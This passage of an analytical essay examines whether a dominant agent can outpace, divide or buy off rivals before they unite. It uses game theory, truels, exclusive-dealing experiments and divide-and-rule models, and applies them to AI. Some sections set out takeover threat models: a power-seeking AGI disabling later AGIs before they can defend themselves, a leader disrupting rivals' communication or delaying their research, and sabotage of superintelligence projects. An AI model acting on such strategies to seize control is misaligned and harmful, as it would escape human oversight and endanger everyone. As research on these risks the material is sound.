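Secrecy can also make it harder to win concessions. Fearon recounts that before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did. It might have got a better offer if the Russians had known how strong it was, but they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them. Revealing the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

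Rivals who know that they might not notice when a secretive agent passes half of the total also have a reason to unite earlier.

More information does not always make rivals less likely to attack. According to Powell, Britain became more certain in 1939 that Hitler's demands exceeded anything it would concede, and this made war more likely. Debs and Monteiro's result depends on the state being able to call off its build-up, so if an agent's power comes from economic growth that it cannot or will not stop, letting rivals see that growth clearly does not remove their reason to attack.

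### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The analysis excludes the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their shares of world output. Forethought argues that advanced AI could change this because a country could turn output into more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. In its simplest model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, at time t,

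Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

The constant k sets how quickly growth speeds up. If k is 0.001 and three agents start with 45, 30 and 25 units, the strongest initially grows at 4.5 percent per period. After 20 periods it has 450 units, while the others have 75 and 50. Its share of the total has risen from 45 to 78 percent.

If the other two instead trade freely and grow as a single economy of 55 units, they grow faster than the strongest agent, and after 18 periods they have 5,500 units to its 237. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, because the others can form a trading bloc. One half is as important here as it was in the military contests.

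The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Forethought thinks it could plausibly pass one half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain from AI would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A country that cut itself off would lose access to essential goods, such as chipmaking machines, but Forethought argues that a leader expecting very fast growth might accept a temporary loss.

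Forethought gives more weight to the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The leader would have to guard against spies and hackers and stop its own companies from selling to the rest of the world. Those companies would have much to gain from selling abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending the current export controls on AI chips.

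A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that copying will become much harder once AI systems do the research, because there will be no human experts to leak secrets and no human teams for spies to join. The reader thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else. But this assumes that the others neither attack it nor impose a very strict trade embargo, the responses that threatened rivals would be most likely to try.

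A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world might also split. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could outgrow the other 49, and 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the other 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or that a single country could outgrow the world alone, since its government could stop any part from breaking away.

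In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, if 100 people are nearly equal in power and decide by majority, a coalition of 51 would split again, but one of 63 would last because 63 is one of the few stable sizes. So the danger of a later split does not rule out a first one, though it may change the size of the winning group.

A country could also grow by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought thinks that claiming these resources could make a leading country's dominance permanent. But it thinks this could create dominance only if a country with a modest lead could claim nearly everything, for instance if a country with 60 percent of world output could seize over 90 percent of the solar system's resources.

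Whether rivals would let this happen also depends on when and how fast the leader's share grows. In the example where the three agents grow separately, the strongest passes one half of all units after about eight periods, and its share rises by less than one percentage point per period on average until then. Its dramatic growth comes later, when the other two can no longer match it even together. Rivals who wait for alarming growth before they unite may therefore act too late.

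### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to act much sooner. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that states will act against any state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that kept control of such a system could dominate the others, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case.

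*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state seeking a monopoly on advanced AI would face sabotage by its rivals. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin by spying on the project and then secretly tamper with its training data or software. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb the data centres or threaten other targets. The prospect of such attacks is meant to deter states from seeking a monopoly.

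Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Its data centres would be easy to spot by satellite, and no current defence could protect them from hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the construction.

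The proposal differs from most models of balancing because the rivals do not have to form a coalition. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state should expect sabotage if even one rival considers its project too dangerous. If they are right, a dominant state could not protect itself by keeping its rivals apart.

Powell's condition helps explain why a state might choose sabotage over negotiation. Superintelligence could shift power so far and so quickly that the leading state could not compensate its rivals in advance. Sabotage is also less destructive than war, so a smaller expected shift might provoke it. But a war in Powell's model settles the contest permanently, whereas a state can restart a sabotaged project and hide it better the next time. Rivals may therefore have to attack repeatedly, risking retaliation each time.

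The threat also depends on rivals being able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, possibly by AI systems that could report whether a data centre was following the rules without revealing its secrets. This fits Debs and Monteiro's finding that rivals can peacefully deter a build-up they can see, but are more likely to attack on suspicion if it is hidden. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a new training method that made existing chips much more productive might give rivals little warning.

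## Can a faster agent win before a coalition forms?

Rivals need time to notice a threat, agree on a response and prepare it. A dominant agent that wins within that time never faces their combined power. It may have begun building its power before its rivals did (a head start). It may also need less time to carry out an attack (execution speed), or answer its rivals' moves sooner than they can answer its own (reaction speed).

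Speed helps most when the contest is decisive. If the agent with 45 units fights its rivals one after the other instead of together, its chance of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.65 when m is 2, and from 0.12 to over 0.99 when m is 10.

An agent that isn't sure it will be quick enough takes a bigger risk when m is high, because a united coalition will almost certainly beat it. If m is 2, attacking leaves the agent with more on average than the 45 units it has now, as long as the rivals' chance of uniting in time is below 80 percent. If m is 10, that chance has to be below 62 percent.

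### When it pays to move first

An agent that moves early can remove an opponent before the opponent can act, which is called pre-emption. It can also commit to a course of action that others then have to accept. In the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competition, when one firm commits to a large output first, its competitor's best response is to produce less.

But an early move can make the mover a target. Game theorists study this danger with the truel, a duel with three participants. *Quantum two and three person duels*, by Flitney and Abbott, gives an example in which Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob two thirds of the time, and Charles always. They shoot in that order until only one is left, and anyone may shoot into the air instead.

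Bob and Charles shoot at each other, since each is the other's most dangerous opponent. Alice's best strategy is to shoot into the air while both are alive. If she killed Bob, Charles, who never misses, would kill her next, but if she waits, she gets the first shot at whichever of them survives. Waiting gives her a 0.40 chance of being the last one left, compared with 0.31 if she shoots at Charles and 0.26 if she shoots at Bob. When she waits, Charles's chance is only 0.22.

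Charles does badly partly because he shoots last. If he went first, followed by Alice, he would kill Bob, and Alice would have a single shot at him before he killed her too. His chance of surviving would be 0.67. The strongest player can therefore overcome being the others' preferred target if it acts before they do.

Going first is less attractive when all three players are perfect shots. A player who kills one opponent becomes the only target of the other, who shoots next. Flitney and Abbott note that with unlimited rounds, nobody wants to be the first to kill, so all three survive.

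This peace breaks down if everyone knows when the truel will end. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) study players who never miss. Each player wants above all to survive, then wants as few surviving opponents as possible, and dislikes one opponent more than the other. When the number of rounds is fixed, somebody always shoots.

If a three-way duel has only one round, the first player usually shoots into the air, the second kills the third, and the first two survive. Shooting into the air fails if both opponents dislike the first player most, because the second then holds its fire so that the third can kill the first. Since the first player will die whatever it does, it shoots the opponent it dislikes more, and the other opponent kills it. A dominant agent that both its rivals fear most is in a similar position, because it cannot make itself safe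 by waiting.

With more rounds, there is exactly one survivor. If there is a player whom neither opponent dislikes most, that player wins.

*Truel in the Sun* (2020), a summary of research by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, reports that the best marksman is in a weak position in many versions of the game. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an exception, in which the game ends with no prize for anyone if all the players decline to shoot in succession. The two better shots act before the weakest and can sometimes hold their fire so that the weakest has to pick a target. The strongest then has the best chance of surviving. But the game also has the usual equilibrium, in which the two better shots aim at each other.

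Truels also leave out an important benefit of a quick victory, because killing an opponent doesn't make a player a better shot. An agent that seizes a rival's resources becomes harder to beat. With m at 2, absorbing the agent with 25 units raises the strongest agent's chance of beating the agent with 30 from 0.69 to 0.84.

### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study a similar race between AI systems. They consider artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that plan strategically and seek power, and ask whether the first of them would disable all later ones. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, each AGI first goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The takeoff lasts equally long for both the leader and the laggard. The result depends on three other times:

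- Lag time is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the laggard needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack permanently disables a target that has not completed its defence, and always fails against one that has. The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The laggard is safe after the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins alone if

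attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the laggard finishes its takeoff 30 days after the leader and then needs five days to build a defence. The laggard is then safe 35 days after the leader's takeoff ends. If an attack takes ten days, the leader strikes 20 days before the laggard finishes its takeoff, and wins. If an attack takes 40 days, the laggard completes its defence five days before the attack and survives.

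Small uncertainties about these times can matter when the race is close. Suppose all three times are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five days for the lag and attack times and one day for the defence time. If an attack takes ten days on average, the leader's chance of winning is still almost 1. If it takes 40 days on average, the leader's chance of winning is 0.24, even though the laggard would be safe if every time were exactly average.

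The attacker has the advantage in the model, because even a laggard that starts at the same time as the leader has to finish its defence before the leader can attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that defence may well take longer, at least at first. In a cyberattack, the attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find one weakness, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly all its weaknesses is much safer, so heavy investment by both sides may favour defence.

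Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also disagree with Bostrom about whether the shape of a takeoff matters. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system began driving most of its own improvement. This makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, where only the lag, attack and defense times count. But the model assumes that the two sides' relative capability doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if it did, the shape of the takeoff would matter.

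### What if the agents can choose?

In the basic model, the leader always attacks and the laggard always defends. Both know which is ahead, act only once without seeing the other's choice, and cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AGI choose the action with the best expected result. The leader's choice depends heavily on how bad a failed attack would be. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 45. If it values a failed attack at 40, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 8 percent, but if it values a failed attack at 0, that chance must be above 45 percent.

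The laggard may also attack, but it succeeds only if

attack time + lag time < defence time

If an attack takes ten days and the laggard is 30 days behind, its attack can succeed only if the leader needs more than 40 days to defend itself. The laggard would have no defence while it prepared its attack, and the leader could strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the laggard to attack only if it is very confident that the leader will not.

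An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead has the same worry, so uncertainty about rank makes both sides more likely to defend. The usual view that uncertainty about strength causes wars does not apply here, because it assumes that well-informed opponents could agree on a settlement, and these agents cannot bargain.

Having more AGIs also gives defence an advantage over attack. A leader that wants sole control has to beat each rival before that rival completes its defence, and probably has to divide its resources between the attacks. Each AGI also faces more potential attackers.

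One of the model's most disputed assumptions is that the agents cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's argument that a laggard gains little by making concessions if the leader cannot commit to not attacking later. Critics reply that AI systems might be able to make agreements they cannot break. A leader and a laggard could then avoid a damaging conflict by dividing control according to their power.

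Some critics also expect more realistic models to favour the leader, since it could use its extra information and resources in many ways besides a single attack. For example, it might lengthen the lag by delaying its rivals' research while it prepares to strike.

### How much time does a coalition need?

Even in the version with many AGIs, each rival defends itself alone. The following extension, which is an illustration and not part of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's work, adds a coalition. Suppose that no rival can withstand the leader alone, but that a joint defence would succeed. The rivals then also need time to detect the threat and agree to act together, and the leader wins if

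attack time < lag time + time to detect and agree + defence time

The lag time is now the lag of the last rival whose help the coalition needs. All times in the table are in days from the end of the leader's takeoff.

| Attack time | Lag time | Time to detect and agree | Defence time | Joint defence ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 5 | Day 45 | The leader wins |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 5 | Day 35 | The rivals survive |
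| 40 | 30 | 10 | 5 | Day 45 | The leader wins |
| 40 | 15 | 10 | 5 | Day 30 | The rivals survive |

If its rivals take ten more days to agree, a dominant agent benefits exactly as much as if its lead were ten days longer. It can therefore gain time by disrupting its rivals' communication as well as by working faster.

Rivals can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance. In the third case, if they agree on a joint defence while the last of them is still catching up, the defence is ready on day 35 and they survive. But to agree that early, they must recognize the danger before the leader can attack, when they may still see each other as the greater threat.

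Faster execution also gives rivals less time to discover the plan. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding out on each day of preparation, they will discover a 10-day preparation 40 percent of the time and a 40-day one 87 percent of the time.

### Would a small lead in AI be enough?

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast power grows. Suppose that every AI developer's power doubles at the same regular interval. If that interval is a year, a developer with a six-month lead has 1.4 times as much power as each of its rivals, and any two of them can beat it together. If the interval is three months, the same lead makes it four times as powerful, and it would take four equal rivals to match it. In general, a leader is predominant over n equal rivals if

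lead > log₂(n) × doubling time

Some writers on AI think that a modest lead could be decisive even if AI develops gradually. They argue that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910, so a lead of about 30 years was once enough. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

The comparison with 1939 is open to several objections. The German army needed more fuel and steel than the world of 1910 could have supplied. The United States had a similar technological lead when it invaded Afghanistan and still failed politically. A large country also starts with a substantial share of the world's resources, while a project with a hundred-thousandth of world output would have to double in size about 17 times, relative to everyone else, to match the world economy.

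The writer who made the comparison later said the original argument contained a big mistake, but another writer thought its main claim still held.

A leader could extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using the ones everyone else publishes. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 innovations a year, and three developers make 45, 30 and 25 more, which they keep secret. After a year, the leader has access to 1,045 innovations and the second developer to 1,030. The gap grows by 15 every year, even though the leader produces only a small fraction of the world's innovations.

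But if the second and third developers share their secrets, they have 1,055 innovations between them and overtake the leader. Those who think a small lead is enough reply that such combinations are rare. The second to tenth most powerful countries could also join together to beat the most powerful one, but they don't usually try. On this view, developers are more likely to form two or three alliances of similar strength than to unite against the leader.

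An alliance may also have more trouble keeping secrets than a single project because more people have access to them. A single leak can give the leader what the allies have learned. If the leader benefits from its rivals' research but they don't benefit from the leader's, the alliance has to be considerably more productive to catch up.

Secrecy is expensive, however, because a developer that doesn't sell its best technology earns less than its competitors and can buy less computing power. Investors might cover the losses for a few years. But if AI made the whole economy grow very quickly, those investors would soon be poor compared with the owners of companies that did sell. A government might keep a secret project going for longer by taxing the growing economy. A company could also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works.

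Other sceptics doubt that any AI system will gain such a lead. Wealth, military power and business revenue are all unequally distributed, but one person, country or company rarely has more than 80 percent of the total. They also doubt that a leading AI would want to use force, since war is wasteful and risky and the AI could become very rich by trading. The reply is that the losses from a war may be small compared with what the winner would control afterwards. A leader that expects to lose its advantage soon may also feel that it has to act before then.

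Rivals are unlikely to wait passively while a leader pulls ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of artificial superintelligence (ASI), predicts that China will monitor American AI development closely. It also warns that a country with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI projects. Close monitoring would help rivals detect a threat sooner, but interference would extend the leader's advantage.

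Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race to build it increases the risk of war between great powers.

### What does reacting faster gain?

Reaction speed is hard to measure in war, but online shops provide some evidence, because researchers can record how quickly one shop responds to another's prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that market. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. The fastest retailers quickly followed price changes by slower ones.

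The retailer that changed its prices daily charged 10 percent more for the same products than the fastest retailer, and the two that changed theirs weekly charged about 30 percent more. Five retailers are a small sample, and the fastest may have charged less for other reasons, such as lower costs. But Brown and MacKay show that a difference in speed can produce this pattern even when firms are otherwise identical.

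Suppose that two firms have no costs, and that each sells this many units:

100 − 20 × its own price + 15 × its rival's price

The table compares what happens when both set their prices at the same time with what happens when one is slow and the other can always respond.

| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if both set prices at once | 4.00 | 320 |
| Slow firm | 4.78 | 329 |
| Fast firm | 4.29 | 369 |

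The slow firm knows that if it sets a low price, the fast firm will lower its own and win back many of the customers. So the slow firm sets a higher price, and the fast firm charges slightly less and takes more of the market. Both firms earn more than before, but the fast one gains much more.

The fast firm has an advantage because it moves second, after its rival has made a decision it cannot quickly change. In a letter to Britain's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown stress that the firms are not colluding, and that the fast one has "simply outmaneuvered its slower rivals".

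An agent that can also commit to a rule for reacting may gain even more. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm whose algorithm follows a fixed rule over many periods while its rival adjusts more slowly. The firm can push up prices by itself, even if the rival cares only about immediate profit and could not take part in a cartel. It can earn more than it would under full collusion. In simulations, a rival that learned from experience how to set its prices soon behaved as the fast firm wanted.

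A dominant agent that reacts much faster than its rivals might discourage a coalition in a similar way. The first rival to take a hostile step would expect a response before its partners could help, so each might wait for another to go first. The analogy is limited because competing shops cannot seize each other's resources, and the slow firm in the example is better off than it would be against an equally slow competitor. Rivals who expect to lose everything have more reason to risk going first.

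Adjusting faster can also hurt the agent that does it. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) examines firms that choose how quickly their algorithms move toward more profitable prices. An algorithm that adjusts too quickly undercuts its rival but also makes the rival cut its own prices faster, so both firms lose profits they could have made if prices had fallen more slowly. Each firm may therefore prefer a slower algorithm. Similarly, a dominant agent that responds to every move as fast as it can could provoke its rivals into acting sooner.

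## Can the dominant agent buy off or threaten enough of its rivals?

A dominant agent that is too slow to win before its rivals unite may still be able to prevent a winning coalition by paying or threatening only some of them to stay out. Suppose an agent with 45 units faces four rivals with 20, 15, 12 and 8 units, a total of 55. If the stronger side always wins, the agent only has to keep the rival with 12 units out of the coalition, because the other three have just 43.

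The dominant agent has to buy off or threaten more of its rivals if the outcome of a fight is uncertain. When m is 2, its chance of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.52 if the rival with 12 units stays out, and to 0.79 if the rival with 20 units also stays out.

Bribes may also use up the power that the agent needs for the fight. Suppose the agent has 45 units. If it buys off the rival that has 12, the other three have 43 between them, so it must pay less than two units to stay strong enough to beat them. If it buys off the rival that has 20, the others have only 35, and it can pay almost ten. The largest rival may therefore be the best one to bribe, even if it asks for more.

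### Paying buyers to shut out a competitor

Economists have studied this kind of bribery most closely in markets, where an established seller, the incumbent, pays buyers to sign exclusive contracts, which bar them from buying from anyone else. Scholars of the Chicago School, beginning with Aaron Director and Edward Levi in 1956, argued that an incumbent could not profit from such contracts if their only purpose was to keep out a competitor. Buyers buy less at a monopoly price, so each loses more than the incumbent gains. If a buyer loses 9 by signing and the incumbent earns only 7 as a result, the incumbent cannot afford to compensate the buyer.

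*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed that this argument fails if the competitor needs several customers to cover its costs. In the paper's example, a competitor needs 15 of a market's 100 customers, so the incumbent can keep it out by signing 86. A customer who expects 86 others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the competitor will stay out anyway.

An incumbent can fund its bribes partly from what it earns on buyers it doesn't bribe. In a case with three buyers, the incumbent earns 7 from each, each buyer loses 9 if it has to buy from the incumbent, and the competitor needs two free buyers to enter. The incumbent pays two buyers 9 each to sign with it, which leaves only one free, so the competitor stays out. The incumbent spends 18 and earns 21. The two buyers who signed are no worse off than if the competitor had entered, but the third loses 9 and receives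 nothing. Before payments, the buyers lose 27 in total, 6 more than the incumbent earns.

In effect, the incumbent uses its profit from the buyer it does not pay to compensate the two it does. This works whenever

number of buyers × profit from each > number of buyers it must sign × loss to each

### Offers made at once, in turn or in secret

If the incumbent has to offer every buyer the same terms, it cannot compensate all three, since that would cost 27. But offering each buyer 1 may be enough, because all three will sign if each expects the other two to sign. If each expects the others to refuse, all three refuse and the competitor enters. Rasmusen and colleagues suggest that the incumbent can influence these expectations, for instance by making sudden offers that expire before the buyers can talk to each other. Buyers may also infer from the offer that it will succeed, because the incumbent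 gains nothing by making an offer that fails.

Segal and Whinston (2000) corrected part of this analysis and showed that an incumbent that can treat buyers differently does not have to rely on confusion among them. If two of three buyers each receive full compensation, they will sign regardless of what they expect the third to do. In a reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the correction and stressed that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions.

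The incumbent does even better if it approaches the buyers one at a time and each can see what the earlier ones did. If the first buyer refuses, the incumbent can still pay the other two 9 each and keep 3. The first buyer foresees that it would then lose 9 without compensation, so it might as well sign for nothing. The second buyer is in the same position, because the incumbent would respond to a refusal by paying the third. It also signs for nothing, and the incumbent keeps all 21.

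The following table applies this reasoning to different levels of profit, with each buyer's loss fixed at 9.

| Incumbent's profit from each buyer | Different offers, all at once | Offers in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Pays 18, keeps 3 | Pays nothing, keeps 21 |
| 5 | Cannot afford to pay two buyers | Pays the first buyer 9, keeps 6 |
| 4 | Cannot afford to pay two buyers | Cannot keep the competitor out |

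When the profit is 5, the first buyer has some bargaining power because, if it refused, the incumbent would have to spend 18 to earn 15 and would give up. The first buyer therefore signs only if it receives 9. Once it has signed, the second can no longer bring in the competitor by refusing, because the incumbent would then pay the third buyer 9 to raise its earnings from 5 to 15. Bribing the first buyer is therefore enough to make the second sign for nothing. When the profit is 4, signing the third buyer would still cost 9 but raise earnings by only 8, so the second buyer can bring in the competitor by refusing.

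Making offers secret can both hurt and help the dominant agent. If each buyer sees only its own offer, a generous payment to one does not discourage the others. But a buyer who assumes the others will sign anyway has no reason to hold out for more.

Buyers who can talk to each other have a good chance of defeating equal offers. They can agree to refuse, and none of them gains by breaking the agreement as long as the others keep it. Talk is less useful against an incumbent that pays two buyers slightly more than their losses, since those two prefer to sign. Stopping those two from signing would take a binding agreement, probably one in which the third buyer compensates them for refusing. If all three could commit to acting together, the incumbent would have to pay them at least 27, but it has only 21.

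The buyers' relative size matters too. *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal, 2022) studies markets where one buyer may be large enough to support the competitor alone. Such a buyer never signs for less than its full loss, so the incumbent cannot keep the competitor out cheaply. The incumbent may still sign up all the small buyers for nothing, because each expects that if it refused, the incumbent would pay the large buyer to sign. The competitor then enters, but only the large buyer benefits. A dominant agent might similarly subdue its weaker rivals even if it cannot buy off the strongest.

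### How people respond to such offers

Landeo and Spier (2009) tested these ideas in a laboratory in *Naked Exclusion*. One participant played the incumbent and two played buyers. The incumbent chose among four possible payments, and both buyers then decided at the same time whether to accept. No participant played the competitor, which entered only if both buyers refused.

Landeo and Spier varied whether the incumbent could offer the buyers different amounts and whether the buyers could first tell each other what they intended to do. These messages were not binding. In some sessions, a computer replaced the human incumbent and repeated offers from an earlier session.

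When the buyers could not communicate, they often failed to refuse together, even if the incumbent had to make them all the same offer. Letting the incumbent make different offers to these buyers did not help it keep the competitor out more often. Communication made exclusion less common when offers had to be equal, and led incumbents to offer more. But when buyers could communicate, incumbents kept the competitor out more often if they could make different offers. Incumbents also tried to divide the buyers more often when the buyers could talk. Unequal treatment therefore seems most useful against opponents who would otherwise coordinate.

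Buyers were more likely to accept offers from a person than the same offers from a computer. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, suggests that buyers may feel a sense of fairness towards a human seller and want to return a favour, at the expense of a competitor they never meet. When Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a participant who played the competitor and could message the buyers, exclusion became less common and incumbents made more generous offers.

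Landeo also reports an experiment by Smith (2011) in which incumbents succeeded less often when they had to sign up a larger fraction of the buyers, while the number of buyers had no clear effect. This fits the theory, and suggests that a dominant agent close to predominance should find it easier to buy off enough rivals, since it has to keep fewer of them out of the coalition.

*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) compared offers made to both buyers at the same time with offers made in turn, in an experiment with 198 students at the University of Copenhagen. Each group again had one incumbent and two buyers, and participants played 20 rounds with changing partners. If both buyers refused, they earned 500 points each and the incumbent earned 50. If either accepted, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment it had accepted, and the incumbent earned 500 minus its payments.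 A buyer therefore needed a payment of 335 points to be fully compensated. The table gives averages over all rounds.

| Type of offer | Exclusion rate | Total payments when exclusion succeeded | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at once | 53% | 286 | 143 |
| Different, at once | 59% | 254 | 166 |
| In turn, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 214 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 194 |

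Approaching buyers one at a time clearly helped the incumbent. Being able to make them different offers at the same time did not significantly raise the exclusion rate. Hiding the first offer from the second buyer also made no significant difference, though the second buyer still knew whether the first had accepted.

The results departed most from the theory in how much incumbents paid. When the incumbent made offers to buyers one at a time, it should have needed to pay at most one point. But first buyers almost never accepted offers of 35 points or less, and incumbents offered them more than 180 on average. Second buyers had much less bargaining power, and incumbents offered them only about five points once the first buyer had accepted.

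Incumbents also earned less when they tried to divide the buyers. When they made different offers to the two buyers at the same time, about 27 percent of the pairs of offers gave one buyer more than 335 points and the other very little. These pairs earned the incumbent 119 points on average, compared with 183 for all other pairs. Moderate offers to both buyers often succeeded because the buyers failed to coordinate on refusing, and they cost less than one very large bribe.

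The evidence on secret offers is mixed. In an earlier version of their paper, Landeo and Spier (2008) found that secret offers reduced the incumbent's power to exclude profitably. Boone and colleagues ran a further treatment in which neither buyer saw the other's offer. The exclusion rate did not change significantly, and exclusion cost the incumbent less than it did with equal offers.

### Punishing whoever proposes resistance

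In these contracts the incumbent can only offer money, but a ruler can also take it away. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, study a ruler who taxes two groups of producers and can be removed only if both groups act together. If one group proposes removing the ruler, the ruler announces new taxes and payments for that period before the other group decides whether to join. The ruler can tax the group that proposed resistance as heavily as possible and give the proceeds to the other group for staying loyal.

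For example, suppose each group produces 50 units per period. The ruler normally takes 20 from each group, and can take at most 40 before people start to hide what they produce. If group A proposes resistance, the ruler takes 40 from A, gives it to group B, and lets B keep its own 50. B has 90 in this period and 30 in every later one, whereas it would have 50 in every period if it helped remove the ruler. B stays loyal if it values each period at less than two thirds of the one before.

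A foresees this. Proposing resistance would leave it with 10 units instead of 30, so it stays silent, and the ruler goes on taxing both groups. The ruler must be able to pay the bribe, even though it never has to do so.

This strategy is easier for a ruler with other sources of money, such as foreign aid or natural resources. With another 60 units to give to B, the ruler could keep B loyal as long as B valued each period at less than 83 percent of the one before. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier discuss Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire as a ruler who used such funds.

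More patient opponents are harder to buy off because they give more weight to later periods, when the ruler will tax them again. The ruler can respond by taking less. If it normally took only ten units from each group, B would stay loyal at any value below 80 percent, even without the extra funds. The threat of resistance can therefore limit what the ruler takes, even if nobody resists.

The ruler's promise also has to be credible, at least for one period. If the ruler could keep the 40 units after B had refused to join, B would gain nothing by staying loyal. The punishment requires a target, and the ruler can't single one out if the groups can organize in secret and act at the same moment.

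### Harming one group and sharing the gain

In Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's model, the ruler exploits both groups and uses favours only to stop a revolt. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Weingast (1997) considers a ruler who harms one group and shares some of the gain with the other. The ruler needs the support of at least one group, so the two groups can stop any abuse by opposing it together, but a group loses something by opposing the ruler.

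Suppose groups A and B each have 8 units, and opposing the ruler costs a group 1 unit. The ruler tries to take 6 units from B and give 2 of them to A. If both groups resist, the ruler fails and each group has 7. If neither resists, A has 10 and B has 2. A therefore prefers to accept its share, and B does not resist alone because it would lose another unit without stopping the ruler. In a single encounter the ruler would not need to bribe A, because A would keep 8 units by standing aside and only 7 by helping B.

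The bribe becomes important when the groups expect to face the ruler again. They might then defend each other, on the understanding that a group which refuses to help will get no help later. If a refusal by A would end mutual defence and leave the ruler to choose a victim at random in each period, A would do better to help B today as long as it valued each period at least a quarter as much as the one before. This threshold rises to 60 percent if the ruler shares the gain with the group that stands aside, because A then gains more by refusing to help now and loses less when mutual defence ends.

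Even a patient A will not help B if A expects the ruler to favour it forever. A would then have 10 units in every period, compared with 8 if the groups defended each other. The ruler can therefore divide patient opponents only if the favoured group trusts the ruler not to turn on it later.

Weingast finds an example of broken trust in seventeenth-century England. The crown had weakened the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. James II then moved against the Tories too, and the two parties joined forces to remove him in 1688. Weingast argues that their settlement, which set out what a king could not do, helped protect against later abuses. When groups agree in advance on what counts as an abuse, each can be more confident that the others will oppose a ruler who commits one.

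### When a bribe cannot buy safety

When a dominant agent wants hegemony, the rivals it bribes must expect it to attack them too once the others are gone. A ruler who lives off taxes has some reason to keep both groups alive, and courts can enforce contracts between buyers and sellers, but neither constraint applies to this agent.

This may make it impossible to bribe a rival that looks ahead. Suppose again that the agents have 45, 30 and 25 units, and that the stronger side always wins a contest and takes the loser's resources. The strongest agent wants the agent with 30 to stand aside while it attacks the agent with 25. Winning would give it 70 units, enough to defeat the agent with 30 next, so a small bribe is worthless to that agent. To be safe afterwards, the agent with 30 needs half of the total, so the strongest would have to pay it 20 units. But if the strongest pays that much before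 the attack, it has only 25 units left and is no stronger than its victim. A promise to pay after the attack would not be credible.

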